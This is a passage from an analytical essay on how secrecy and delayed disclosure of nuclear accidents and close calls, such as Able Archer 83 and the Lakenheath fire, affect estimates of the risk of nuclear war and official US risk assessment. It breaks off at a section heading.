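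A colleague of Jones's compared every volume on the website with an earlier stored copy and found no other deletion of this kind, so the case is not evidence of a wider purge. The committee of outside historians that oversees the series might have objected, but the removal does not appear in its minutes from 2022 to 2025, and the Trump administration dismissed all nine members in April 2025. The missing pages are still easy to find on the Archive's website, but a reader who relies on the official history will find only a note that 15 pages have been redacted.

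### How dangerous was it?

Several historians think that popular accounts have greatly exaggerated the danger. Miles names Mark Kramer, Gordon Barrass, Raymond Garthoff, Beatrice Heuser and Vojtech Mastny among them. They accept that some Soviet forces raised their alert level, but deny that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for a real attack or considered striking first.

Miles argues that nearly every claim that NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer alarmed Soviet leaders goes back to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain. Gordievsky remembered an urgent KGB telegram of November 8 or 9, which has not been found in any archive. RYaN, the Soviet project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack, was still in development. East German and Czechoslovak military intelligence described the exercise accurately and without alarm. The Politburo dealt mostly with domestic business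 at its meetings on November 15 and 24, whereas in September it had held an emergency meeting about the Korean airliner shot down by Soviet forces.

Miles also says that the Soviet alert ended on November 9, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Commanders who feared that the exercise concealed an attack would have had most reason to stay on alert then. This argument would be strong if the date were certain, but according to the Board's report, the Soviet air force suspended ordinary flights until November 10, apparently to keep aircraft available for combat.

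Later testimony is less useful because both sides can quote it. Soviet generals told interviewers that nobody had expected an attack, but few generals would want to admit that a drill had frightened them. Gordievsky had reasons to make his secrets sound important. Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, told his superiors in 1983 that he saw no preparations for war, and Miles cites this as a reason for their confidence. But in a reply to Barrass, the National Security Archive quotes Rupp as saying in 2015 that the Soviets had been "completely convinced" that the exercise was cover for a real strike.

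Much of the dispute comes from treating two claims as one. There is little support for the claim that Soviet leaders came close to ordering a first strike, and the Politburo records count against it. There is better evidence that air force units in East Germany and Poland prepared for nuclear combat, and that an American alert in response might have led to escalation. This evidence comes from intercepts reported in 1983 rather than later recollections, although outsiders know those reports mainly through Perroots's summary, which appeared after Miles published his article. The State Department's historians, who had access to classified files, wrote that the Soviet motives remained "unclear."

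Several missing documents would help to settle the matter:

- KGB telegrams from November 8 and 9 would show whether Moscow told its officers abroad that an attack might be under way.
- The orders to the Soviet air armies would show what reason commanders gave for the alert, and whether crews actually loaded nuclear weapons.
- Any record of what advisers told the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, would matter because he was too ill to attend the Politburo.
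- The NSA's reports would let historians check Perroots's reading of them.
- The full British report would show what the first government to raise the alarm really believed.

Both sides expect the British report to support their case. The Archive describes it as the first comprehensive warning that the exercise could have provoked a Soviet attack. Barrass, who served on the committee that prepared it, says it is even more reassuring than the American report. Britain could settle this part of the argument by releasing the report. Establishing what Soviet leaders believed depends mainly on Russian records, and the KGB's archives have never been generally open to scholars.

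### Thirty-two accidents or a thousand

The Pentagon's official list has 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980 and none since. Eric Schlosser, the journalist who wrote *Command and Control*, used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a 225-page Defense Department document, "Accidents and Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons." It has about 1,000 entries for July 1957 to March 1967, or roughly 100 a year, compared with an average of about one a year on the official list.

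The official list of 32 accidents and the longer list of 1,000 entries count different things. Drollette (2023) asked Schlosser to explain the military's terms in *Interview with Eric Schlosser*. The official list counts "Broken Arrows," accidents that cause an unauthorized launch or jettisoning of a weapon, a fire, an explosion, a release of radioactivity or a full detonation. A "Bent Spear" is damage to a weapon without danger to the public, and an "Empty Quiver" is the loss, theft or seizure of one. Schlosser admits that many of the 1,000 entries are trivial, so the gap between the lists does not mean that the Pentagon hid 968 disasters.

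Schlosser argues that the official list of 32 accidents is a poor guide to which events were most dangerous. By his count, 16 of the 32 could not have caused a nuclear explosion, in some cases because the bomb had no nuclear core. The list also omits accidents that could have caused one. In January 1961, at the Lakenheath air base in England, a pilot starting an F-100 fighter accidentally dropped its fuel tanks onto the runway. The fuel caught fire, and flames engulfed a hydrogen bomb under the aircraft. Firefighters put out the fire before the bomb's high explosives detonated. According to Schlosser, the American and British governments denied that the accident had happened.

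Schlosser showed the longer list to Bob Peurifoy and Bill Stevens, two leading safety engineers at Sandia National Laboratories during the Cold War, and they had never heard of many of the incidents. Other mistakes probably left no written record. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory, told Schlosser that on a visit to a NATO base in 1960 he watched a crew pull the arming wires out of an atomic bomb as they unloaded it, which started the arming sequence. Schlosser believes there have been hundreds of serious incidents, if not thousands. The lower figure is plausible, but confirming it from the list would require sorting the dangerous entries from the trivial ones.

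An accident can also be on the official list while the public knows little about how serious it was. The public knew that a B-52 bomber had crashed near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961. Records declassified later provided official evidence that one of its two hydrogen bombs had gone through every arming step but the last. A single switch had prevented the explosion, and engineers later found defects in identical switches.

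### How long close calls stay hidden

The table gives the disclosure delay, the time between an event and its first substantial public account, for eight close calls. The selection favors well-known cases.

| Event | Year | Became public | Delay | Route of disclosure | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb engulfed in burning fuel at Lakenheath, England | 1961 | 2013 | 52 years | FOIA request by Schlosser | Officially denied at the time |
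| Soviet submarine B-59 readies a nuclear torpedo near Cuba | 1962 | 2002 | 40 years | Testimony of a crew member | Yes: whether the captain gave the order |
| Nuclear-armed interceptors wrongly ordered to take off at Volk Field, Wisconsin | 1962 | 1993 | 31 years | Scholar's archival research and interviews | No major dispute |
| Training tape produces a false Soviet attack on US warning screens | 1979 | 1979 | Days | Press reports, confirmed by the Pentagon | No major dispute |
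| Soviet satellites report American missiles; Stanislav Petrov judges it a false alarm | 1983 | By 1993 | At most 10 years | Article by a retired Soviet general | Yes: what Petrov told his superiors |
| Able Archer 83 | 1983 | 1988 | 5 years; 32 for the Board's report, 38 for Perroots's memo | Defector's account, then declassification | Yes: how alarmed Soviet leaders were |
| Russia mistakes a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack | 1995 | 1995 | Days | Russian news reports and President Yeltsin's remarks | Yes: how close Yeltsin came to a decision |
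| US bomber carries six nuclear-armed cruise missiles to Louisiana by mistake | 2007 | 2007 | Days | Leak to the *Military Times* | No major dispute |

Events tended to become public quickly when many people had seen them or a leader chose to talk. The 1979 alarm sent fighters into the air, and Yeltsin told reporters that he had used his nuclear briefcase. Events inside a submarine or on a closed base could stay secret for decades, however dangerous they were. In March 2022, India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan. India acknowledged the mistake two days later, after Pakistan had made the incident public.

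Several of the disputes are about whether one person prevented a catastrophe. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* gives the popular version of the 1983 satellite alarm, in which Petrov broke protocol by not informing his superiors. Miles reports that Petrov dismissed the alarm at once and that the General Staff in Moscow immediately accepted his judgment. If Miles is right, the satellite system was flawed but commanders were slow to believe in an attack, which is much more reassuring than if preventing a war had depended on one man's disobedience.

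The same uncertainty affects the best-known survey of such cases, *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis and Pelopidas, 2014), published by Chatham House, the London policy institute. It used declassified documents, testimony and interviews to examine cases of near nuclear use from the Cold War to the present century. It concluded that inadvertent use was more likely than most people had thought, and that individuals had several times averted it, often by disobeying orders or procedures. The cases show that warning systems and procedures fail. But people who believe they prevented a war are more likely to talk about it than people who nearly caused one, so a survey that depends on testimony may overstate how often individuals prevented nuclear use. Archives can have the same bias. Mastny notes that East German intelligence officers shredded many files in 1989 but kept some that made them look competent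 or peace-loving.

### Which events are missing

American events dominate the table because American records are the most open. Four of the eight involve only American weapons or warning systems, and none involves China, India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea. Schlosser says that nobody knows how many nuclear weapon accidents have occurred worldwide. He suggests using a country's industrial accident rate as a rough guide to how well it manages complex technology, which would imply a poor record for the Soviet Union. This approach is reasonable, but it cannot replace a count of actual accidents because nuclear forces often get better staff and equipment than ordinary factories.

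The delays also make recent decades look quieter than they were. Someone compiling the same table in January 1985 would have found only one of the six events that had happened by then, the 1979 alarm. By 2000, seven of the eight events had happened and five were public. The two that were still not public, Lakenheath and B-59, were arguably the ones that came closest to a nuclear explosion. An event from 2005 with a delay as long as theirs would not become public until the 2040s or 2050s, so an estimate of the yearly risk cannot assume that a recent lull in known events is real.

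Part of the decline in reported accidents is real. The United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers constantly in the air in 1968, arsenals are far smaller than they were in the 1980s, and Schlosser himself thinks that today's weapons are much safer. But the Pentagon's list exaggerates the improvement because its definition of an accident excludes some serious failures. The six cruise missiles flown in 2007 sat unguarded for hours without anyone knowing they were missing, but the flight did not count as a Broken Arrow because nothing burned, exploded or leaked.

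Evidence of an accident can go unnoticed even after a file is declassified. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked for accidents during the Cuban missile crisis by reading military histories and operational logs and interviewing veterans. He found several that historians had missed in 30 years of studying the crisis, mostly to understand decisions in Washington and Moscow. In one, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm at bases across the region. At Volk Field, the alarm was wired incorrectly and signaled pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them after Duluth reported that the intruder was probably a bear.

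## How do hidden records affect estimates of the chance of nuclear war?

Missing records of accidents and false alarms matter more because there has been only one nuclear war, too few for outsiders to estimate the risk by counting wars. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives several reasons to reject the rate of about 1.4 percent a year that one war in 72 years suggests. When the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, no other country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. The chance of war also rises and falls with events such as the conflict in Ukraine. Several incidents since 1945 might have ended in war, so the count could have been higher.

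The absence of nuclear war since 1945 rules out only high estimates. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3 percent every year, the world would have had about a 9 percent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. With an annual chance of 0.5 percent, the chance of avoiding one would have been 67 percent, and with 0.1 percent, 92 percent. Avoiding nuclear war was more likely than not at both 0.5 and 0.1 percent, so its absence is weak evidence for choosing between them.

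Outsiders can make more progress by breaking the path to nuclear war into steps and estimating the chance of each, or by asking experts to estimate the overall chance. Hidden records affect these methods differently.

### Multiplying the steps to war

In 2008 Martin Hellman, a professor emeritus of electrical engineering at Stanford, estimated the chance that a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis would lead to war between the United States and Russia. His equation, as Baum and colleagues set it out, is:

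*full-scale wars per year = initiating events per year × chance that an event becomes a crisis × chance that the crisis leads to nuclear use × chance that nuclear use becomes full-scale war*

Hellman took the first two numbers from history. He counted three initiating events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year: the Cuban Missile Crisis, President Reagan's threat of a new naval blockade of Cuba, and NATO's missile defense system in Eastern Europe. One of the three became a full crisis, so he put the chance of that step at 0.33. He had no comparable history for the last two steps, so he used a range of 0.1 to 0.5 for each.

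The first two numbers multiply to about 0.02. Multiplying by the third gives a yearly chance of nuclear use between 2 and 10 in 1,000, the range that Scouras (2019) reports in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*. Multiplying by the fourth gives a yearly chance of full-scale war between 2 and 50 in 10,000. This 25-fold spread comes entirely from the third and fourth steps, which have no historical record.

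Baum and colleagues object that Hellman should have used ranges for the first two numbers as well, because three events make a very small sample and a slightly different history might have produced one or five. Both numbers are uncertain, but discovering hidden initiating events that never became crises would not change their product. If archives revealed two such events, there would be five events in 50 years instead of three, but only one in five would have become a crisis instead of one in three, so the product would still be one crisis in 50 years. The estimate would change if the archives revealed another crisis as serious as the Cuban missile crisis, or new evidence of how close that crisis came to nuclear use.

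Hellman also proposed that scientific and engineering bodies study how often deterrence is likely to fail. Scouras (2021) writes in *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a book from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, that the proposal eventually led Congress to require a National Academies study.

### Fourteen scenarios and no total

Hellman covered one route to war, and Barrett and colleagues covered another, false warnings between the United States and Russia. Baum and colleagues tried to cover every route between any nuclear states:

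*nuclear wars per year = (threats per year × chance that a threat provokes a first strike) + (false beliefs of nuclear attack per year × chance that such a belief prompts a launch)*

The first half of the sum covers scenarios in which a government knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons and decides to use its own. It may be fighting a conventional war, supporting one through proxies, or facing a crisis without fighting. Each of these situations can escalate deliberately or inadvertently, which makes six scenarios. In the second half, a government strikes first in the mistaken belief that it is retaliating. Four scenarios begin with a false alarm, caused by a military exercise, a harmless civilian event, a human error or faulty equipment. Another four begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as an accident or a terrorist attack.

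Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents as evidence for the rates, but they did not calculate a probability. That would have required knowing how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about this. Lewis and Pelopidas concluded that the world had been lucky. In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017) examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and judged that they ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant." He thought the people in charge had nearly always been careful.

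Researchers also disagree about what to count. In *Historical Case Study*, a chapter of the Johns Hopkins book, the political scientist Andrew Bennett listed 12 occasions on which leaders contemplated using nuclear weapons and 13 on which accidental or unauthorized use was possible. He counted the Cuban missile crisis once on the second list, although it included 12 separate incidents. *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down*, a post by the forecaster Wildeford (2022), covers only accidental risks and counted ten. Much of the gap between 10 and 60 therefore comes from differences in definition rather than from secrecy.

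Even a list of 60 incidents has obvious gaps. Baum and colleagues found no incidents that might have caused an accidental nuclear explosion on foreign soil. Yet the fire around an American hydrogen bomb at Lakenheath, England, had been public for about five years, and they classified the 1968 crash of an American bomber in Greenland as a domestic accident. Anyone who took the empty category to mean a rate of zero would be badly misled. Baum and colleagues warn that their list is probably incomplete, and Bennett rightly concludes that a public list can give only a lower bound on the number of close calls.

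### Asking experts for a number

Expert elicitation does not require a complete record. Researchers ask experts for a probability and leave them to weigh the history, the politics and the gaps in the record. Asking for numbers also prevents some misunderstandings. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at 30 percent but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance," which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favorable.

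In 2005, Senator Richard Lugar's office asked 79 specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The median was 20 percent, but the answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Only 18 specialists chose the most common band, 1 to 9 percent. Scouras observes that most of the specialists must have been wrong, since the true figure can lie in only one band. The survey did not record their assumptions or reasoning, so nobody can tell who relied on bad information and who relied on bad arguments.

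Individual estimates also vary widely. In a table of such estimates, Scouras contrasts two men who managed the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war at between 1 in 3 and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later put the chance of nuclear war at no more than 1 in 100. Neither knew at the time of his estimate that a Soviet submarine had readied a nuclear torpedo. The table also includes estimates of the chance that terrorists would explode a nuclear bomb. David Albright put it at 1 percent over ten years, while Graham Allison and William Perry each put it at 50 percent. Richard Garwin estimated a 20 percent chance per year of an attack on an American or European city, or about 90 percent over a decade.

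More recent studies are more careful. In the largest, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues recruited 110 specialists in nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters," people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. They had access to information sheets, explained their answers in writing, and spent a median of nine hours on two surveys.

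The table compares the results with those of earlier surveys. Its last column spreads each probability evenly over the years it covers.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 1997 | 23 non-experts | Same | 30% | 0.71% |
| 2005 | 79 security specialists | Nuclear attack within 10 years | 20% | 2.2% |
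| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons reduce the human population by at least 10% by 2030 | 1% | 0.11% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | Same | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% | 0.24% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | Same | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2024 | 401 members of the public | Same | 10% | 0.5% |

The 1997 answers come from research that Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) describe in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The 2022 answers come from a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about catastrophic risks. The surveys used different definitions of the event, so the yearly figures should differ somewhat even if all the respondents had the same views about the world. For example, the use of a single nuclear weapon in a war would count under the 1997 definition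 but probably not under those used in 2022 or 2024.

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. In 2024 the middle half of the experts gave answers from 1 to 18.5 percent, and the middle half of the superforecasters from 0.15 to 2.3 percent. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions settled within six months, so their record does not show that they can forecast 20 years ahead.

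Forecasts over shorter periods can vary even more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of being killed by a Russian nuclear strike on London in the following month. The highest estimate, 0.02 percent, was 4 million times the lowest.

### What happens when the number of close calls doubles

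Some outsiders estimate the risk directly from the list of close calls. Suppose the public knows of *n* close calls over *T* = 80 years, none of which led to war. If *p* is the chance that a close call leads to war, then:

*annual risk = (n ÷ T) × p*

This simple version assumes that close calls happen at a steady rate, that they are independent and equally dangerous, and that the list is complete.

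If experts fix *p* at 1 percent, 10 close calls give an estimated annual risk of 0.125 percent, and 20 give 0.25 percent. Secrecy that hides half of the close calls would therefore halve the estimate.

The result changes if the assessor estimates *p* from the same list. A common method, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After *n* close calls without a war, the estimate of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). Ten close calls then give an annual chance of war of 10/80 × 1/12, or about 1.04 percent, and twenty give 20/80 × 1/22, or about 1.14 percent. Doubling the list barely changes the answer because each newly discovered event makes close calls look more common but less likely to end in war. The annual estimate never exceeds 1 in 80, or 1.25 percent, however long the list grows.

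Laplace's rule assumes that the first close call was as likely as not to cause a war, though the rule may look more objective than an expert's estimate of 1 percent. Because of that assumption, its result for ten events is about eight times higher than the expert's. Wildeford used a milder starting assumption, which amounts to estimating *p* as 1/(*n* + 11). An assessor could also start at 1 percent and revise it only slowly.

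| How the assessor sets the chance of war per close call | Annual risk with 10 known | Annual risk with 20 known | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 0.125% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Starts at 1%, revised slowly: 1/(*n* + 100) | 0.11% | 0.21% | 83% |
| Starts at about 9%: 1/(*n* + 11) | 0.60% | 0.81% | 35% |
| Laplace's rule: 1/(*n* + 2) | 1.04% | 1.14% | 9% |

The effect of a hidden event on the estimate therefore depends on how confident the assessor already is in a particular value of *p*. An assessor who is confident treats a new close call mainly as evidence that close calls happen more often than previously thought, while one who is unsure also treats it as evidence that people and machines usually catch mistakes in time.

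*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses* takes the first view. It borrows a ratio of about 100 close calls to one actual event from other fields. On that ratio, if there have been many more nuclear close calls than the public knows about, war was very likely and the world has survived against the odds. But if each close call has a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving 100 is 37 percent, and the chance of surviving 500 is less than 1 percent. If archives revealed 500, it would be more sensible to conclude that the ratio is wrong for nuclear weapons than that the world had been that lucky. Bennett gives another reason to doubt the comparison. Aviation and anesthesia have enough accidents and near misses to study, and few people in those fields are trying to cause a disaster, whereas a nuclear war could be deliberate.

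Nuño Sempere, another forecaster, pointed out in a reply to Wildeford that people can study close calls only in a world where civilization has survived them. If a large war would have left few or no researchers, anyone studying the record today would find it peaceful whether *p* was high or low, and so should revise *p* downward less than Laplace's rule implies. How much less is disputed, and the argument is weaker for a small nuclear war, which would leave plenty of people to record it.

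### How near each event came to war

The details of one event can matter more than the existence of several others. If there were ten close calls, as before, each with a 1 percent chance of leading to war, the annual risk would be 0.125 percent. If a newly opened file showed that one of them had a 1 in 3 chance, the low end of Kennedy's range for the Cuban crisis, the estimate would rise to 0.53 percent a year, although the number of events would be the same. Archivists would have to find 32 more events with a 1 percent chance to raise the estimate that far.

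These details are also the hardest to establish. Baum and colleagues say a nuclear launch happens when a state's inclination to use its weapons exceeds its threshold for doing so. Outsiders may know that a crisis or an alarm raised the inclination, but they rarely know how far it remained below the threshold. By one account, two of the three senior officers on the Soviet submarine near Cuba favored launching the torpedo, and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Bennett asks whether this means the odds of nuclear use were one in three, or whether Arkhipov usually won such arguments. Outsiders could answer that from a file only if somebody had written down how the officers normally behaved. The submarine's communications officer, however, later said that the crew was never close to launching intentionally.

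Estimates fall further below the true risk if governments are most likely to hide the most dangerous events. Suppose there were 20 close calls in 80 years. Sixteen were minor, with a 0.5 percent chance of war each, and four were grave, with a 10 percent chance each. The average annual risk was then 0.6 percent. If the public knows of only 12 of the minor events and one of the grave ones, an assessor who judges each of these 13 events correctly will still estimate the annual risk at only 0.2 percent.

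Knowing how many events are missing would not be enough to correct the estimate. If a trustworthy official revealed that there had been 20 close calls but described none of the missing seven, the assessor might assume that they resembled the 13 on the public list. The estimate would then rise to about 0.31 percent, still only half the true figure. The assessor could not detect the mistake from the fact that no war occurred, because the chance of avoiding war was about 61 percent even with all 20 events.

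The estimate could also be too high. Suppose all four grave events became public because they alarmed so many people, while eight of the 16 minor ones stayed secret. The assessor would get 0.55 percent from the public list, close to the true figure, but would raise the estimate to 0.92 percent by assuming that the missing events were as dangerous as the known ones.

The known disclosure delays fit both possibilities. The Lakenheath fire and the submarine incident stayed secret for decades, but the 1979 false attack warning became public within days. Assessors who know only how many events are missing should therefore widen their range of estimates in both directions, but more on the high side, because one grave event can add more risk than dozens of trivial ones.

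### Has accidental war become less likely?

Wildeford found ten accidental incidents that might have led to a nuclear exchange, none of them since 1995. He put the chance of another such incident between 2022 and 2032 at about 28 percent, and the chance that it would escalate at about 5 percent. Multiplying these gives 1.4 percent, but he estimated the chance of an accidental exchange in that decade at about 2 percent. After combining his estimate with other forecasts, he put the chance of any nuclear exchange, accidental or deliberate, at about 6 percent.

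He had reasons besides the quiet record to think the danger had fallen. Early computers and sensors registered weather and other harmless events as missiles, and better equipment should produce fewer false alarms. The world's arsenals had shrunk from more than 63,000 weapons in the 1980s to fewer than 14,000. Relations between the nuclear powers had been calmer since the Cold War, though he noted that this might be changing.

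The main objection is that incidents may be disclosed only long after they happen. Bennett raises the same concern about the apparent decline in accidents with American weapons. The list of ten incidents also implies that seven of the nine nuclear states have never had one, which a reader of Wildeford's post doubted.

A rough calculation shows how much delayed disclosure could explain the lack of known incidents after 1995. Ten incidents in the 50 years to 1995 is a rate of two per decade. At that rate, one would expect about 5.4 more by 2022, when Wildeford wrote. If all such incidents became public quickly, the chance of hearing of none would be less than 1 in 200. The chance would be about 1 in 15 if only half became public quickly and the rest stayed secret throughout, and about 1 in 4 if only a quarter became public quickly.

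Disclosure delay can therefore explain the lack of reported incidents only if most incidents stay secret for decades. This is possible, since only three of the eight well-known close calls in the earlier table became public within days. A low rate of disclosure would make the lack of reports weak evidence that the danger has declined, but it would not show that the danger has stayed the same. The case for a decline would then rest on the better equipment, smaller arsenals and calmer politics.

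The apparent lack of recent incidents also depends on what counts as an incident. Baum and colleagues include a 2013 case in which Russian radar detected two missiles over the Mediterranean, which turned out to be part of an Israeli missile defense test, and the false missile alert sent to phones in Hawaii in 2018. As far as anyone knows, neither came close to causing nuclear war, but several incidents on the older lists may not have either.

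Other changes may have raised the risk. Another of Wildeford's readers argued that China was adopting launch on warning, which means firing before incoming missiles land, and that a contest among three large nuclear powers would be less stable than one between two. The same reader doubted that modern warning systems are safer overall, because they now form larger, more complicated networks that can fail in new ways.

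Close calls can also lead governments to make their systems safer. Luisa Rodríguez estimated the chance of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia at 0.38 percent a year. *Samotsvety Nuclear Risk Forecasts March 2022* (2022) argues that this is too high for the period since the Cold War, partly because governments had learned from past close calls. Secrecy limits that benefit because only the country that hid an incident can learn from it, even though other nuclear states may be running similar equipment.

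### Missing secrets or different views of deterrence?

Forecasters often disagree even when they have the same facts, which suggests that missing facts are not the main reason they disagree. Participants in the 2024 study had the same information sheets, yet the median expert's forecast was five times the median superforecaster's. In 1997, nuclear experts and interested laypeople gave almost the same median answer, so specialist knowledge made little visible difference there.

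People who gave Williams and colleagues low forecasts mostly cited public facts and general beliefs. They said that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that retaliation makes an attack irrational, and that most leaders want to avoid catastrophe. People who gave high forecasts cited conflicts between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decline of arms control. Declassifying old alarm records would not settle these arguments, because they are about how leaders will behave.

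Williams and colleagues found little evidence that different views of deterrence explain the spread in forecasts. They asked participants to rank three statements about whether nuclear deterrence is fragile or robust. Experts who called it inherently fragile gave higher median forecasts of catastrophe, while superforecasters who did so gave lower ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The groups were small and the statements crude, so the study could have missed a real link.

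The study also contains indirect evidence about secrecy. Experts affiliated with governments tended to give lower forecasts than others, and those in advocacy organizations tended to give higher ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Experts affiliated with governments also may not hold security clearances. The experts who were worst at predicting their colleagues' answers gave a median forecast of 25 percent, compared with 2 percent for those who were best at it. Some of the highest forecasts may therefore have come from people out of touch with their field, though the field could be wrong.

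Participants also considered how future events would change their forecasts of a catastrophe. The median expert would not change the forecast if an accidental nuclear explosion happened before 2030. About half would raise it, but roughly 15 percent of participants would lower it, some because they thought the accident would frighten governments into acting. A newly declassified accident from the 1960s would therefore probably not change the median forecast much either. After a mistaken nuclear attack, however, the median expert would triple the forecast, so records showing that leaders had come close to launching on a false warning might change more minds than a longer list of damaged bombs.

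In a 2022 project described in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, forecasters put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year at 0.35 percent and thought escalation would most likely begin with an accident or a false alarm. Anyone who shares this view has more reason to care about hidden warning records than someone who expects a war to start by deliberate decision.

Forecasters who all lack the same records can agree and still be wrong, so the spread of their forecasts is a poor measure of the harm secrecy does. Scouras writes that during the Cold War, American strategists concentrated on a massive, deliberate surprise attack. Records that emerged later suggest that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were arguably more likely to lead to nuclear use. Researchers could measure the effect of hidden records directly by collecting forecasts before and after a major declassification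 and comparing the shift in the median with the remaining disagreement among forecasters.

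## Do officials with access to secrets know how large the risk is?

Officials with security clearances can read many of the records that outside forecasters lack. Researchers on a study that Congress ordered in 2019 found officials who knew a great deal about particular threats, but few who were trying to assess the overall risk of nuclear war. The study did not directly test whether officials estimate that risk better than outsiders do.

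### A study in two phases

Congress told the Department of Defense to hire the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science. The Academies appointed a committee of 12, led by William Ostendorff, a retired Navy officer, and Élisabeth Paté-Cornell, a specialist in risk analysis at Stanford. The committee included Scott Sagan, whose archival research had uncovered the mistaken alarm at Volk Field.

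The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) is the fullest public account of the work. In the first phase, the committee used only public information and published an unclassified report on the scenarios, earlier research and available methods. In the second, it held classified meetings over seven months with officials from the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and Strategic Command, which commands American nuclear forces. It asked them who was assessing which risks, how, and whether leaders used the results.

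The full second report was never made public because it was judged to contain controlled unclassified information. An abbreviated version, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), was released first, with five findings, four conclusions and no recommendations. A longer but still abbreviated version followed in 2024, with nine findings, eight conclusions and one recommendation.

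Much of the material that appeared only in the 2024 version is criticism. The National Academies' 2023 version described Strategic Command's main risk assessment, but did not list the dangers the assessment leaves out or include the finding that other agencies ignored it. Neither version identifies which text counted as controlled, so some of these passages may have been cut for length. A list of the missing dangers could conceivably help an adversary, but citizens would also need it to judge how well the government understands the risk.

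### What the government assesses

Most official analysis covers narrow questions, such as how well a radiation detector works at a port or which foreign stores of nuclear material most need better security. The National Academies found few efforts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism. One exception was a Department of Homeland Security model that calculates the risk of terrorist attacks with nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons. For nuclear war, the main exception was Strategic Command's "risk of strategic deterrence failure" assessment.

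Strategic Command produces one of these assessments for each nuclear-armed adversary and updates it daily, using information from the intelligence agencies, other departments and allies. Its analysts try to work out what the adversary's leaders want and believe and how they reason, then watch how those leaders respond to American statements, exercises and alerts. The commander summarizes the results each week for the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Early in the Russia-Ukraine crisis, the President was briefed on the assessment at least twice.

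Because the assessment is qualitative, a president can learn from it that the danger from Russia has grown since last week, but not whether the yearly chance of war is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000.

The strategy documents and military plans that Strategic Command has to follow also limit the official assessment to threats that nuclear-armed adversaries pose to vital American interests. The committee found that this excludes minor conflicts, the effects of AI, cyber and space technology, and accidental or inadvertent launches. Baum and colleagues listed 14 routes to nuclear war. Eight of them begin with a government wrongly believing that it is under nuclear attack, and the official assessment apparently covers none of those eight.

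Other agencies either did not know about the Homeland Security and Strategic Command assessments or dismissed them. The committee concluded that both assessments might therefore get too little use and scrutiny. It accepted that Strategic Command had to protect its sources, but recommended sharing the command's assessment more widely within the government. It also thought Strategic Command could release the assessment's general scope and method for outside experts to review.

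### Why intelligence is only half of the analysis

Most of the officials who dealt with nuclear war strategy relied on what a National Academies committee called "intelligence-informed leadership judgment," meaning they read intelligence reports and drew their own conclusions. This method is quick, which matters in a crisis, but the committee warned that it is prone to bias and groupthink, and that small groups of experts tend to consider too few possible outcomes.

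The rules governing American intelligence agencies create a further problem. For long-standing reasons of oversight, the agencies study foreign governments ("red," in military jargon) but leave the American side ("blue") to others. They do not analyze how foreign governments interact with American plans and choices, and they do not usually assess American vulnerabilities or the consequences of an attack.

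The risk of war depends on the choices of both sides. In November 1983, for example, Perroots had to decide whether to recommend an American alert in response to the Soviet one. He could learn what the other side had done from a report on Soviet forces, and what an alert would involve from American plans. To judge the danger, he also needed to know how Soviet commanders would react to an American alert, and how American commanders would react in turn. The committee considered it impossible to analyze the risk that deterrence will fail without also analyzing likely American choices.

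Decision makers from across the government told the committee that they wanted broader analysis, some of it done outside the Department of Defense, and that they worried about missing signs of a rare but disastrous surprise.

### What the damage models count

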